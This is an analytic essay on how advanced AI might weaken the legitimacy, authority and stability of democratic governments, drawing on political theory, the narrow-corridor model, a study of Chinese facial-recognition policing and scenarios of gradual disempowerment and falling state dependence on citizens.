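# How Advanced AI Affects the Legitimacy and Stability of Democratic Governments

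## What legitimacy, authority and stability mean

Democratic governments depend on large numbers of people obeying the law, mostly without being forced to. Political philosophers and social scientists study why people comply and whether they should, mainly using the terms legitimacy, authority and stability. Artificial intelligence has raised these questions again. Some writers argue that powerful AI could weaken democratic governments by replacing the citizens whose work and taxes they need, corrupting elections, substituting opaque software for officials who give reasons, or making companies stronger than states. Others answer that AI companies base their decisions on their near-term commercial position and give little weight to what happens to governments. Both positions use words that people tend to use loosely, so whether they conflict depends on exactly what each claims.

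### The right to rule and the belief in it

Normative legitimacy is a government's right to rule, whatever its citizens believe. Perceived legitimacy is citizens' belief that their government has that right, and surveys can measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces this second sense to the German sociologist Max Weber, who held that a regime is legitimate when its people have a certain faith in it. Weber's *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) names three grounds for that faith: long tradition, the charisma of a leader, and trust in legality, meaning valid rules and competent officials. Weber wanted to explain social behaviour, and he thought that faith in a social order made people's behaviour more regular than self-interest or habit could.

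Philosophers who use the normative sense disagree about where the right to rule comes from. John Locke based it on the consent of the governed, within limits set by natural law, while Jean-Jacques Rousseau based it on the democratic justification of the laws. For Thomas Hobbes, it was enough that the sovereign protected people. John Rawls treated legitimacy as a weaker demand than justice. On his view, a democratic government does not lose its right to rule just by passing an unfair law.

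In *The Legitimation of Power*, Beetham (1991) attacked Weber's definition of legitimacy as belief from within social science, calling Weber's influence on the subject "an almost unqualified disaster". If legitimacy were only belief, rulers could manufacture it with good publicity, and the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 would have to be explained as a failure of public relations. Beetham proposed that power is legitimate to the extent that it follows established rules, that beliefs shared by rulers and ruled can justify those rules, and that the ruled show their consent through actions such as voting or swearing allegiance. Breaking the rules produces illegitimacy, a gap between the rules and shared beliefs produces a legitimacy deficit, and the withdrawal of consent produces delegitimation.

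His example was the British electoral system. Its results had moved further and further from the votes cast, while people's beliefs about fair representation had not changed. He argued that the system's legitimacy had therefore weakened before anyone publicly said so.

Beetham's test falls between the two senses because it measures a government against its own society's values, rather than against a universal moral standard or an opinion poll. Recent writing on AI sometimes misses this distinction. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites Beetham for a definition of legitimacy as the widespread belief that power is rightful, which is very close to the definition Beetham wanted to discard. The choice of definition affects what counts as evidence. A poll showing that citizens trust an automated benefits office would be strong evidence of its legitimacy on Abiri's definition but weak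 evidence on Beetham's.

### Authority, state capacity and stability

Authority is the standing to issue decisions that people treat as binding, combined with people's actual obedience to them. It differs from bare power, which works through threats and offers and does not require respect from the people subject to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority*, most philosophers also think that the duties authority creates do not depend on the merits of each command. For example, a driver stops at a red light on an empty road because the law requires it, even if she thinks stopping there is pointless.

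The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of legitimate authority. He argued that an authority claims to give people reasons that replace their own, rather than reasons to weigh alongside them. An authority is effective if it gets people to act on its directives, but to be legitimate it must also pass what Raz called the normal justification thesis. This requires that people are likely to do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, if they follow its directives than if they rely on their own judgement. For example, a shopper who accepts a food inspector's ban on a contaminated product will avoid poisoning more reliably than one who tests everything at home. The thesis does not require a vote, so a sufficiently competent set of automated rules might pass it. This is one reason to treat consent and procedure as separate supports of a democratic government.

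State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Scharpf's *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998) lists the powers that democratic theory usually takes for granted: to tax residents, to regulate what they do, to requisition their property and services, and to require them to risk their lives. Scharpf thought this picture was idealised, because governments that let capital cross borders freely have to compete for taxable revenue. Capacity also needs people and equipment. Weber held that rulers keep their administrative staff loyal through pay and social honour, and that fear of losing these rewards binds staff to the ruler more decisively than belief in the ruler's legitimacy does.

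Stability is a government's ability to keep its constitutional form through shocks, which is different from how good the government is. Beetham links stability to legitimacy by arguing that rulers who lack legitimacy can hold on with incentives and sanctions, but they need much more coercion and have nothing else to fall back on once it fails. The East European governments had come to depend on the threat of Soviet invasion, so once Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew it, only the timing of their collapse remained uncertain.

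Some scholars, including Theda Skocpol and Michael Mann, explain obedience by the resources that rulers can use to compel it, and leave legitimacy out. Beetham replied that this treats all power as if it worked like power in a prison, when people also obey because they recognise rules and keep promises. He seems right about how people behave. But his further point, that rule by force takes a lot of resources and is prone to collapse, depends on how many resources and willing people coercion requires, and technology can change both.

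### Input, output and throughput

Scharpf divided democratic legitimacy into two kinds, using phrases from Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. Input legitimacy, or government by the people, comes from citizens' participation, chiefly in elections, and Scharpf required decisions to start from the authentic expression of what citizens want. Output legitimacy, or government for the people, comes from results such as security, services and prosperity. Scharpf included protection against abuse, through individual rights and independent courts for example, because a majority can turn on a minority. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt argued that this division left out the process between participation and results. She called this throughput, and its legitimacy comes from how officials reach decisions: whether they give reasons, work in the open, listen to those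 affected and answer for what they do.

A government that raises the property tax to pay for schools can lack one kind of legitimacy while having the other two. Only input legitimacy fails if unelected officials impose the tax after voters have rejected it, but publish their reasoning, hear appeals and spend the money well. Only output legitimacy fails if a party campaigns on the tax, wins, legislates in public and treats every appeal fairly, but the schools get no better because the tax raises almost nothing. Only throughput legitimacy fails if voters backed the tax and the schools improve, but the tax office will not disclose how it calculates each bill and homeowners cannot contest theirs.

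Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, note a common assumption that good results can make up for thin participation, and that voters' approval can make up for bad results. Good procedure does not make up for a lack of either participation or good results, but bad procedure can cast doubt on both. For example, a homeowner who cannot find out how the office calculated her bill may start to doubt that the money reaches the schools. The elements of good procedure can also conflict, since more openness to outside groups may simply give business lobbies more access.

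Scharpf meant these as arguments for a moral duty to obey, so they primarily concern normative legitimacy. But citizens judge their governments by much the same standards, and they can judge too harshly or too favourably. They may, for example, think an honest appeals board is rigged.

### Two test cases

Suppose that a popular government won its last two elections because someone altered the counts, and that nobody has noticed. Its perceived legitimacy is high, people obey the law and pay their taxes, and polls would show no problem. Yet the government has no right to rule under any theory that bases that right on citizens' consent or democratic lawmaking. It has lost its input legitimacy, and good services help to hide the loss. Raz's account is less clear-cut, since a government that guides people well might satisfy the normal justification thesis even if it won through altered counts.

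By Beetham's criteria the government is illegitimate, whatever anyone believes, because it took power against the rules. The case also shows a weakness in his method. He held that the evidence for judging legitimacy is public, but here it is hidden, so a careful observer applying his criteria would wrongly judge the government legitimate. The government's stability depends on that evidence staying hidden.

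Legitimacy is even harder to judge when officials count every vote correctly but someone has manipulated what voters believe. There may be no broken rule to point to, so the judgment depends on whether the voters' preferences are "authentic", in Scharpf's word. Persuasion is a normal part of elections, and the point at which it makes a preference inauthentic is open to dispute.

A government that won a clean election may lose the ability to enforce its laws, for example when armed groups, or firms with better technology than the police, ignore its courts. Many citizens may still believe in its right to rule, so perceived legitimacy can survive for a time. But the government loses authority, because authority consists partly of being obeyed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on authority points out that a state must be able to compel the unwilling partly to assure everyone else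 that it can do its job. Without that assurance, willing citizens eventually stop obeying too, since people will not keep paying taxes forever while their neighbours pay nothing. Weber defined the state as the body that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in a territory, and by that definition it is doubtful whether a state still exists in such a case.

Philosophers disagree about whether a government that cannot protect its people keeps its normative legitimacy. Under a pure consent theory, it keeps the right to rule even if that right goes unused. Hobbes held that the right lasts only as long as the government protects its subjects. Bernard Williams counted security among the things a state must provide to be legitimate, but insisted that it must also justify how it provides them. On all of these views, the government lacks output legitimacy.

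Of the two governments, the one that holds power by fraud would show no sign of trouble in trust surveys or tax receipts, while the one that cannot govern would still have a clean election report.

### The main argument and the counter-view

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which can write, analyse, plan and act across many fields, and their stronger successors. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, February 2026) describes systems that routinely write, design, analyse and coordinate at levels rivalling human ability, and that screen job applicants, decide on loans and execute trades with minimal human involvement. Governments were early users. Abiri cites a 2020 study of AI use across 142 US federal departments, agencies and subagencies. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) adds that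 AI increasingly informs the decisions of courts, bureaucracies and electoral systems. These accounts are descriptions, not measurements, and developers have released stronger models since February, so they are best read as a minimum for late 2026.

The main argument has three premises.

1. A democratic government's authority rests on its need of its citizens, on their consent through elections, on acceptable procedure and results, and on being stronger than any rival in its territory.
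2. Advanced AI could weaken each of these.
3. Institutions may adapt too slowly to make good the loss.

Therefore the legitimacy or the authority of democratic governments could fall.

The oddest item in premise 1 is the government's need for its citizens. The idea is that a government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to bargain with them, and the bargaining keeps it answerable. (Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's "narrow corridor", the range in which state and society are evenly enough matched for liberty to last, is a related idea.) Consent, procedure and results mainly affect legitimacy, while superior strength mainly affects whether anyone has to obey. The conclusion therefore names legitimacy and authority separately, since a government can lose one and keep the other for a while, as the two test cases show.

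Premise 2 is a claim about what could happen, so it supports little without evidence that it is likely. Abiri gives a procedural reason to take it seriously. When people cannot learn why a system made a decision, even an accurate decision looks arbitrary to them. He points to social media platforms, which widened access to speech and still faced a crisis of trust. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues go further and treat some AI systems as centres of power alongside people, the state and enterprises, though their proposal is conceptual and does not measure anyone's power. Pournaras and colleagues stress that AI could also strengthen democracy by raising participation and supporting public deliberation. And if good results can offset low participation, a government that uses AI to deliver much better services might lose input legitimacy without becoming weaker overall. Schmidt and Wood's asymmetry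 limits that reply, because bad procedure can also discredit the results.

Premise 3 has less support. Pournaras and colleagues write that parliaments and regulators are struggling to keep pace with the technology. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite a mapping of AI governance in which regulation focuses mostly on deployment and monitoring, after developers have made the design choices that are hardest to undo. Neither work measures how fast institutions adapt or would need to adapt.

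The counter-view concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It can be read in two ways. The descriptive reading is that commercial position (revenue, market share, access to capital and computing power, and technical lead over competitors) determines what these companies do in the near term. The dismissive reading adds that people can therefore set aside the danger to governments for now.

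The descriptive reading is compatible with every premise of the main argument, because it is about why companies act and the premises are about what happens to governments, whatever the companies' motives. A paper mill that sets its output purely by the price of paper still pollutes the river below it. If anything, the descriptive reading makes premise 3 more pressing, since companies that give the fate of governments little weight will not slow down to protect them, leaving public institutions to do all the adapting.

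The dismissive reading conflicts with the main argument, mainly over premise 3. Even if AI may one day weaken governments, it could be reasonable to wait if institutions could respond in time once the danger was close, but premise 3 casts doubt on that. The motives of AI companies cannot settle whether waiting is reasonable, so a defender of the dismissive reading needs separate evidence that the danger is distant or that governments can catch up quickly.

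## How AI could shift the balance between state and society

The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson describe a balance between state and society that they call the narrow corridor. Liberty can fail outside it if the state is too weak to keep order, provide services or protect rights, or so strong that society cannot restrain it. They call the weak state the absent Leviathan and the strong one the despotic Leviathan, after Hobbes's name for the sovereign. AI could push a democracy out of the corridor in either direction, depending on whether the state or society gains more from it. This gives the main argument a mechanism but makes it harder to test, because it would seem to be confirmed whether the state grew too strong or too weak.

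### Why the corridor is narrow

*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) models state-building as a contest between the elite that controls the state and the rest of society. The elite invests in state capacity, which it can use to provide public goods or to repress people. Citizens invest in their ability to organise, whether for elections, strikes or protests. The winner sets policy, and more capacity improves a side's chances, though luck also plays a part. Both kinds of capacity become easier to build beyond a certain threshold. Britain, for example, had to train, pay and supervise excise officers across the whole country before its excise tax worked well, but expanding the system after that was easier.

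Because of this threshold, a side that starts far behind tends to stay behind. If the elite starts much stronger, a despotic state develops, as in early modern Prussia. If society starts much stronger, hardly any state develops, as in Montenegro, which had only a powerless theocracy until the twentieth century. If the two start roughly level, as in Switzerland, each keeps strengthening itself to match the other and both end up strong. Acemoglu and Robinson call this an inclusive state. In their model, it ends up with more capacity than a despotic state, because an elite that already dominates has little reason to keep investing.

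The model also implies that the same shock can have opposite effects in different countries. Giving the state more power may move a country with a weak state into the corridor, but push a balanced country into despotism. Whether more powerful AI in government hands is good or bad for liberty therefore depends on the existing balance between state and society. If AI strengthened the state and its citizens equally, a balanced country could stay in the corridor.

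Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that matches or beats 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They give several reasons why the corridor is narrow. People need a state strong enough to enforce rules but not strong enough to oppress them. Officials and social groups both keep trying to expand their power, and the right balance differs from country to country, so governments cannot simply copy each other's institutions. New technology can also shift the balance from outside. They cite research suggesting that factory employment made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress, and democracies adapted in the early twentieth century by introducing social security and formal collective bargaining. In Britain, industrialisation had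 begun well over a century before these reforms.

### More visibility and less discretion

Governments can regulate only what they can measure. The political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott popularised the term "legibility" for how much of society the state can see, and governments have long increased it with birth registers and compulsory financial reports. Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to increase it much further, because software could analyse huge streams of data in real time and predict what individuals will do. Monitoring would also get cheaper. Police now tend to review camera footage after someone reports a crime, whereas an AI model that can interpret video could monitor every feed continuously. A government could then monitor activities it used to ignore and enforce its existing rules more strictly, in the extreme case punishing every minor offence.

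Bullock and colleagues give the example of the rolling stop, when a driver slows down at a stop sign on an empty road without quite halting. Human drivers do this regularly. It is illegal, but Bullock and colleagues see the ban as a way to give traffic officers discretion in borderline cases, and nobody expects a ticket every time. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software also made rolling stops, which led to a recall in 2022 under the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. Bullock and colleagues think the software learned this from data on human drivers, but their point doesn't depend on that. When software drives, the regulator can see every rolling stop and demand a level of compliance that people would find draconian if officers demanded it of human drivers.

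Nobody had changed the traffic law, but when legislators write a rule expecting officers to overlook most breaches, the rule becomes stricter once officials can catch all of them. Citizens then live under a law that nobody voted for in that form, which weakens input legitimacy. They also lose the chance to have an officer consider their circumstances, which weakens throughput legitimacy. Bullock and colleagues see a possible benefit, since full enforcement would expose outdated laws and push legislators to rewrite them. That depends on legislators acting quickly, which is doubtful if premise 3 of the main argument is right. The recall was a mild case, because the regulator dealt with one company and fined no drivers. A city that used cameras to fine every pedestrian who crossed on a red light would frustrate people much more.

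Private groups would gain from AI too. AGI could help people set up financial structures, communication methods and false identities that ordinary analysis cannot penetrate. Billions of AI agents (programs that act on their users' behalf) could also generate so much activity that officials lose track of it. Bullock and colleagues call this a "legibility arms race". Digital payments have already helped both sides. They made economic activity easier to see and helped suppress black markets in countries like India, but Bitcoin gave money launderers new options even though its ledger is public. Organisations built around hundreds or thousands of agents might also outcompete traditional hierarchies. A hostile group could use AGI to coordinate people who do not know they are taking part in a larger plan, even a coup.

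Protecting against a state that is too strong can contribute to one that is too weak, and vice versa. Bullock and colleagues want better encryption and other privacy tools to limit surveillance. They accept that these tools would also hinder legitimate policing, so they suggest legal rules for breaking privacy in defined circumstances. Identity checks would help people deal with deepfakes and AI agents that pose as humans, but they would also make everyone easier to track.

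### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Most of this is prediction, but Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) measured something close to it in *AI-tocracy*. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020, and 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. They also identified 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial-recognition AI, to find what the police and other public security agencies had bought from them.

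The researchers first tested whether unrest leads to AI purchases. When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), AI purchases by its security agencies rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Because something else, such as local economic change, might have caused both, the researchers repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from local weather and from unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. Weather can affect whether people protest, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

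It was harder to find out whether the AI reduced unrest, because troubled places buy more of it, and a simple comparison could make AI look like the cause. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much unrest occurred when the weather favoured it in prefectures that had already bought different amounts of AI. Each extra standard deviation of public security AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, or by about half when agencies had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, and neither did AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools, which makes it less likely that the result just reflects better-run local governments. But the main estimate is imprecise. It is significant only at the 10% level in the basic analysis, although it reaches the usual 5% level with all the controls included.

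A year after buying the technology, Chinese police forces hired fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs. Beetham argued that rule by force takes a lot of resources, but the police seem to have needed fewer new officers to keep control. Within two years of a first contract that followed unrest, suppliers were producing about 49% more software, including commercial products, and they became three times as likely to start exporting. Other governments can therefore buy tools developed partly to meet demand from Chinese police.

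The study shows that facial recognition from the 2010s, which was far short of AGI, was enough to reduce unrest where officials wanted to. It cannot show that elected officials would use the technology this way, or that independent courts, opposition parties and newspapers would let them, because all the data come from China, where one party rules. China is also Acemoglu and Robinson's example of a despotic state, so Beraja and colleagues observed an already dominant state tightening its control. In a country where citizens are well organised, the same purchases of facial recognition might provoke them to organise further. Less unrest also doesn't necessarily mean more legitimacy, since people may stay at home because they are afraid rather than content. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

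### Governments that fall behind

Samuel Hammond, one of Bullock's co-authors, described the opposite danger in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). He forecast that slower governments would either fragment or retreat to a few core functions, and that private organisations would take over many public services, including security. His argument is based on transaction costs, which are the costs of finding people to deal with, bargaining with them and checking that they keep their word. He thinks central regulation exists partly because these costs are high. If AI cuts them, private organisations could do much of the same work better, and people would gradually switch.

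He uses ride-sharing apps such as Uber as a small-scale case. Cities used to license taxis and set the standards, but the apps let customers rate drivers and track journeys. In markets like New York City, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years. The change was fast, but the example is narrow because the cities kept their police, courts and taxes, and the apps relied on all three.

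A weaker state would not necessarily make people freer. Hammond points out that people already accept face scanners at airports and surveillance of their drinking in casinos, because they can always leave. He forecasts that more and more of life will take place inside organisations like these, including gated communities with predictive policing. Someone who can afford to live in only one such community could not easily leave, so their landlord could monitor them closely even if the government is largely absent.

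His timeline gives dates that people can check. He predicts that by 2027, most online content is synthetic and AI-driven malware has infected computers. Between 2032 and 2035, US agencies can no longer keep track of a booming economy, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and tax revenue falls as income shifts from wages to capital and AI accountants complicate everyone's returns. In the late 2030s, families leave the public schools, and neighbourhoods run their own drones and facial recognition. After 2040, many cities turn themselves into company towns, and only a few small, well-run jurisdictions keep the United States from being a failed state.

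Hammond calls this forecast informed speculation. It assumes that the US government changes little or not at all, so it cannot be evidence that institutions will adapt too slowly. He expects some other countries, with high trust and ministerial systems of government, to reform their civil services successfully. On his account, then, whether AI dooms a government depends on how quickly that government reforms.

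### A blackout during a contested election

A government can also lose control suddenly. Suppose the power fails across a large city during a close election, and AI systems run much of the grid. Investigators cannot establish whether the cause was an accident, foreign sabotage or a domestic faction. AI makes their job harder because these systems can fail in ways that their designers did not foresee and that operators cannot quickly diagnose. Engineers who have relied on them for years may also have forgotten how to run the grid without them. Meanwhile, phone networks go down, along with emergency services and digital payments.

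The blackout damages output legitimacy first, since people expect a government to keep basic services running. It then damages the other two kinds. Voters who could not get to a polling station have reason to doubt that the result reflects what citizens wanted, and officials cannot give the public the explanation it is owed. The losing party may accuse the winner of causing the blackout, and nobody can disprove it.

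The government has to respond before it knows the cause. Retaliating against a foreign state over a software fault could start a needless conflict, while treating an attack as a technical problem would make the government look weak. It might also take emergency powers and keep them, in which case a failure of state capacity would have moved the country towards the despotic Leviathan. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely this is, but some precautions are easy to take. Grid operators can practise running the system with the AI switched off, and legislators can decide in advance what happens to an election if the power fails.

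### How fast AI spreads

Governments would have less to fear if AI spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without requiring new forms of government. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to adopt those products, which all happen at different speeds. Narayanan's slides of the same title give programming as an example: large language models were the invention, AI code editors are a product, and early adoption consists of individuals making simple apps. Narayanan and Kapoor think that adoption in safety-critical and other high-stakes work lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators slow it down. They add that benchmark scores measure progress in methods and are a poor guide to economic effects.

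If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments have decades to adapt and premise 3 looks weak. Bullock and colleagues want governments to plan for near-AGI systems within ten years, but they report some evidence that supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In one field trial, a tax department received a machine learning model for detecting bogus firms. Inspections confirmed that the firms it flagged did not exist, but the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the results.

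The same trial shows a gap in the argument. The tax department was slow, but the people running bogus firms do not have to follow its procedures. Safety rules and procurement processes slow hospitals and ministries much more than they slow fraudsters. In Bullock and colleagues' account, the absent Leviathan appears when AI spreads faster outside government than inside it, so a delay of decades inside government could cause the problem. A claim about how fast AI spreads overall does not settle whether this will happen, because it does not compare the two speeds.

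China's police are a different kind of counterexample. Policing is high-stakes work, yet Beraja and colleagues count 28,023 public security contracts with facial-recognition firms between 2013 and 2019, and local agencies bought more within three months of an outbreak of unrest. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that Chinese police face few of the legal checks that slow adoption elsewhere. That seems fair, but it means that democratic institutions cause part of the slowness they describe, and a government that wanted to move faster could remove some of the checks.

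Figures on how many firms or agencies use AI would not resolve the dispute either, because Narayanan and Kapoor can treat high numbers as early adoption and still argue that the larger effects come only when organisations rearrange their work around the technology. To test their view, researchers would need to know how many organisations have rearranged their work in this way, and whether governments are further behind in doing so than the groups they police.

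*AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may well be so, but it is not evidence about how fast AI spreads. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise writers on the other side who treat AGI as a universal solvent for human institutions. The later dates in Hammond's timeline are open to this criticism, since he describes in detail how agencies fail but says much less about how officials, judges and voters would fight back.

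Faster adoption is not a complete answer. In a summary of the paper for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, Bullock warned that criminals and other bad actors would get ahead of a government that adopted AI too slowly, while adopting it too fast, with too few safeguards, would make surveillance easier. Premise 3 is therefore more convincing if narrowed to the claim that safeguards may develop more slowly than the use of AI, whether by officials or by the people they are trying to regulate.

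### Telling the two directions apart

A theory that allows for the state becoming either too strong or too weak can fit any outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor face a similar difficulty in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They ask why anyone should state a worldview that is "almost tautological", and answer that it contrasts with the belief in superintelligence and that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them.

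Acemoglu and Robinson make testable predictions. If two countries have equally well organised citizens and their states gain the same amount of power, the country whose state was already stronger should be more likely to become despotic. Researchers could test this by comparing countries that buy similar AI systems. Acemoglu and Robinson also expect despotism to be harder to escape the longer it lasts. Bullock and colleagues are less specific, but they expect an absent Leviathan when AI spreads faster among private groups than within government. This counts as a prediction only if someone measures the spread before seeing the outcome.

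Some observations would point clearly in one direction or the other.

| What to observe | State becoming too strong | State becoming too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Minor offences | Officials punish nearly all of them | Officials punish fewer each year |
| Taxes on complicated incomes | Audits and revenue rise | Audits and revenue fall |
| Legal disputes | Judges rarely rule against officials | People turn to private arbitrators |
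| Security | Police monitoring covers more of daily life | Private guards and cameras replace the police |
| Protest | Shrinks where police have more AI | Grows into disorder that police cannot contain |

In a country that stayed in the corridor, the state would grow more capable and citizens would still be able to resist it effectively. Its tax agency would catch more evasion, for example, while citizens kept winning cases against the government. If most democracies looked like that after widespread adoption of AI, the fear that AI will push them out of the corridor would be wrong. Surveys of trust in government would be a less useful test, because people can distrust a state for watching them or for failing them.

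A state can also become too strong towards some people and too weak towards others. The US tax agency already shows a mild form of this. According to Bullock and colleagues, it audits many low-paid workers who claim a tax credit, partly because its automated system can handle their simple returns but not the more complicated returns of high earners. They hope more capable AI will even out the audit rates. If the agency adopts such systems and the gap grows instead, a single scale from weak state to strong state could not describe the change.

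## Whether governments would still depend on their citizens

The main argument is that democracy rests partly on the government's need for its citizens as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. That need gives the government a reason to offer them schools, legal rights and the vote, and the reason could disappear if AI could do the work instead. This worry differs from the fear that AI will push a country out of the narrow corridor, because a government could need its citizens less without getting any better at watching or policing them.

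### What rulers need people for

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) builds on the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive to their citizens because they relied on them for labour, taxes and military service. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. The paper cites South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies where investment in education and the rule of law helped bring about democracy two generations later. Even totalitarian rulers need security forces, whose members can refuse orders or stand aside while someone else overthrows the government.

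The essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives an older example. Bronze made good weapons but was very scarce, so ancient rulers could equip only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors, who dominated everyone else. Iron later let rulers arm a large part of the population, after which power spread more widely and economic inequality fell.

Drago and Laine give two reasons, besides states' dependence on their citizens, why states have come to treat people better in the past few centuries: the spread of liberal ideas after the Enlightenment, and the wealth and technology that made it affordable to help the poor. They expect AI to make helping the poor even more affordable and to affect ideas in complicated ways, but also to remove the incentive that dependence creates. The harm from losing this incentive depends on how much of the improvement it explains, and their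 examples do not separate its effect from those of the other two causes.

### Two accounts of how the need could end

Drago and Laine think that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can help or threaten an organisation's hold on power. They argue that once AI does most of the work, a government could live on taxes from AI companies and would no longer gain financially from educating its citizens. They call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse by their people than countries with more varied economies. Some readers object that people will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine reply that even then, parents without jobs could not pay them, and the government would have no financial reason to.

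Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of influence that keep institutions working for people. People exert explicit influence by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also have implicit influence, because an economy or a state that runs on human labour cannot stray too far from what humans need. The researchers think the implicit kind may matter more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. As AI takes over the work, the implicit kind disappears and the explicit kind weakens too. For example, a strike puts no pressure on a company that no longer needs the workers.

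The accounts differ most over who would end up in charge. Drago and Laine expect at least a temporary benefit for the small group of people who own or control AI and the land, energy and computing power it needs. Kulveit and colleagues think that even this group could lose control. They expect competition to push organisations to hand over more and more decisions to AI, because a company or ministry that checks every AI decision will be slower than one that doesn't. On this account, replacing greedy owners with public-spirited ones would not solve the problem. Politicians might still pass laws, but rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, write the text and explain existing law.

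They also differ over how hard it would be to reverse. Drago and Laine believe that people can change the incentives by building different technology. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. They treat the economy, culture and the state as systems that normally correct one another, but expect them to fail together. For example, voters might ask the state to protect jobs, but companies could use their profits from automation to influence both politicians and voters.

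*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios like this one, points out that they assume AI keeps advancing while people steadily lose influence. That assumption needs defending, because people who lose their jobs early on keep their votes, and could elect a government that taxes or restricts AI before it has replaced everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that company influence and the fear of falling behind rival countries would discourage such policies. Those pressures are real, but Kulveit and colleagues have not shown that these pressures would outweigh an angry electorate.

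### The labour market so far

Both accounts require AI to replace most human work, which earlier machines never did. Kulveit and colleagues report that the share of US output paid to workers stayed at around 60% for over a century. Machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and workers moved to tasks that machines could not do. AI might be different because it could also learn the tasks that workers would move to. The stable share doesn't rule this out, but it does mean that the claim needs more evidence than examples of particular jobs that AI can do.

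Drago and Laine predict that AI would replace a firm's workers from the bottom up, which they call pyramid replacement. Large firms with office staff would first hire fewer juniors, which saves money without the bad publicity of layoffs. Layoffs would come later, perhaps during a recession, and move up through management. To explain why, they imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior employee's job faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. They accept that regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow the process, and that robotics lags behind software.

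If this forecast is right, hiring of junior office workers should fall well before total employment does. A fall in such hiring would be only weak evidence for the intelligence curse, because recessions also reduce junior hiring and some juniors may find work elsewhere. The government would still have nearly all its taxpayers. Labour's share of income is a better measure of the government's dependence on its citizens than the number of jobs in any one occupation, because it shows how much of the economy's income still goes to workers.

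Economic models do not settle how far that share will fall. Drago and Laine cite work by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages collapse as machines take over the remaining tasks. But in one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, automation advances quickly but leaves some tasks to people, and wages fall sharply before recovering. The result depends on whether there will still be valuable work that AI cannot do, which is disputed.

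### When revolt stops being worthwhile

Acemoglu and Robinson's earlier book on the economic origins of dictatorship and democracy makes the idea of leverage precise. *Political Economy of Institutions and Development*, a set of lectures by Acemoglu (2024), presents a version of the same model. In this model, a rich minority governs, and the poorer majority cannot vote but can revolt. The rich receive a share θ (theta) of all income, and everyone else receives 1 − θ. A revolt always succeeds and gives the citizens the whole economy, but it permanently destroys a share μ (mu) of what the economy can produce, leaving 1 − μ for them to divide.

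Revolt is worthwhile if the citizens would have more afterwards than before, that is, if 1 − μ is greater than 1 − θ. This simplifies to:

θ > μ

Acemoglu and Robinson call this the revolution constraint. When it holds, the rich have to make concessions or face a revolt.

Suppose that before AI, the rich receive a share θ = 0.6 of output, and a revolt would destroy a share μ = 0.5. Out of every 100 units, citizens receive 40, but they would have 50 after a revolt. Their threat to revolt is credible, so the rich have to concede something. Now suppose that AI raises θ to 0.8 and μ to 0.9. Citizens receive only 20 units, but a revolt would leave them with 10. Although inequality has grown, citizens would lose by revolting, so the rich no longer have to concede anything.

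The rich must give citizens at least as much as they could get by revolting, which is 1 − μ. In the example, this minimum falls from 50% of output to 10%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that rising inequality does not by itself produce a rebellion that would correct it.

It is less obvious that AI would raise μ. A factory can stop working if its managers and suppliers leave, but rebels who captured a data centre might be able to keep it running much as before, in which case AI would make revolt less destructive. In the model, every revolt succeeds, but AI could change the chance of success more than it changes the damage. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to help governments stop unrest early, and to replace soldiers and police who might have refused to fire.

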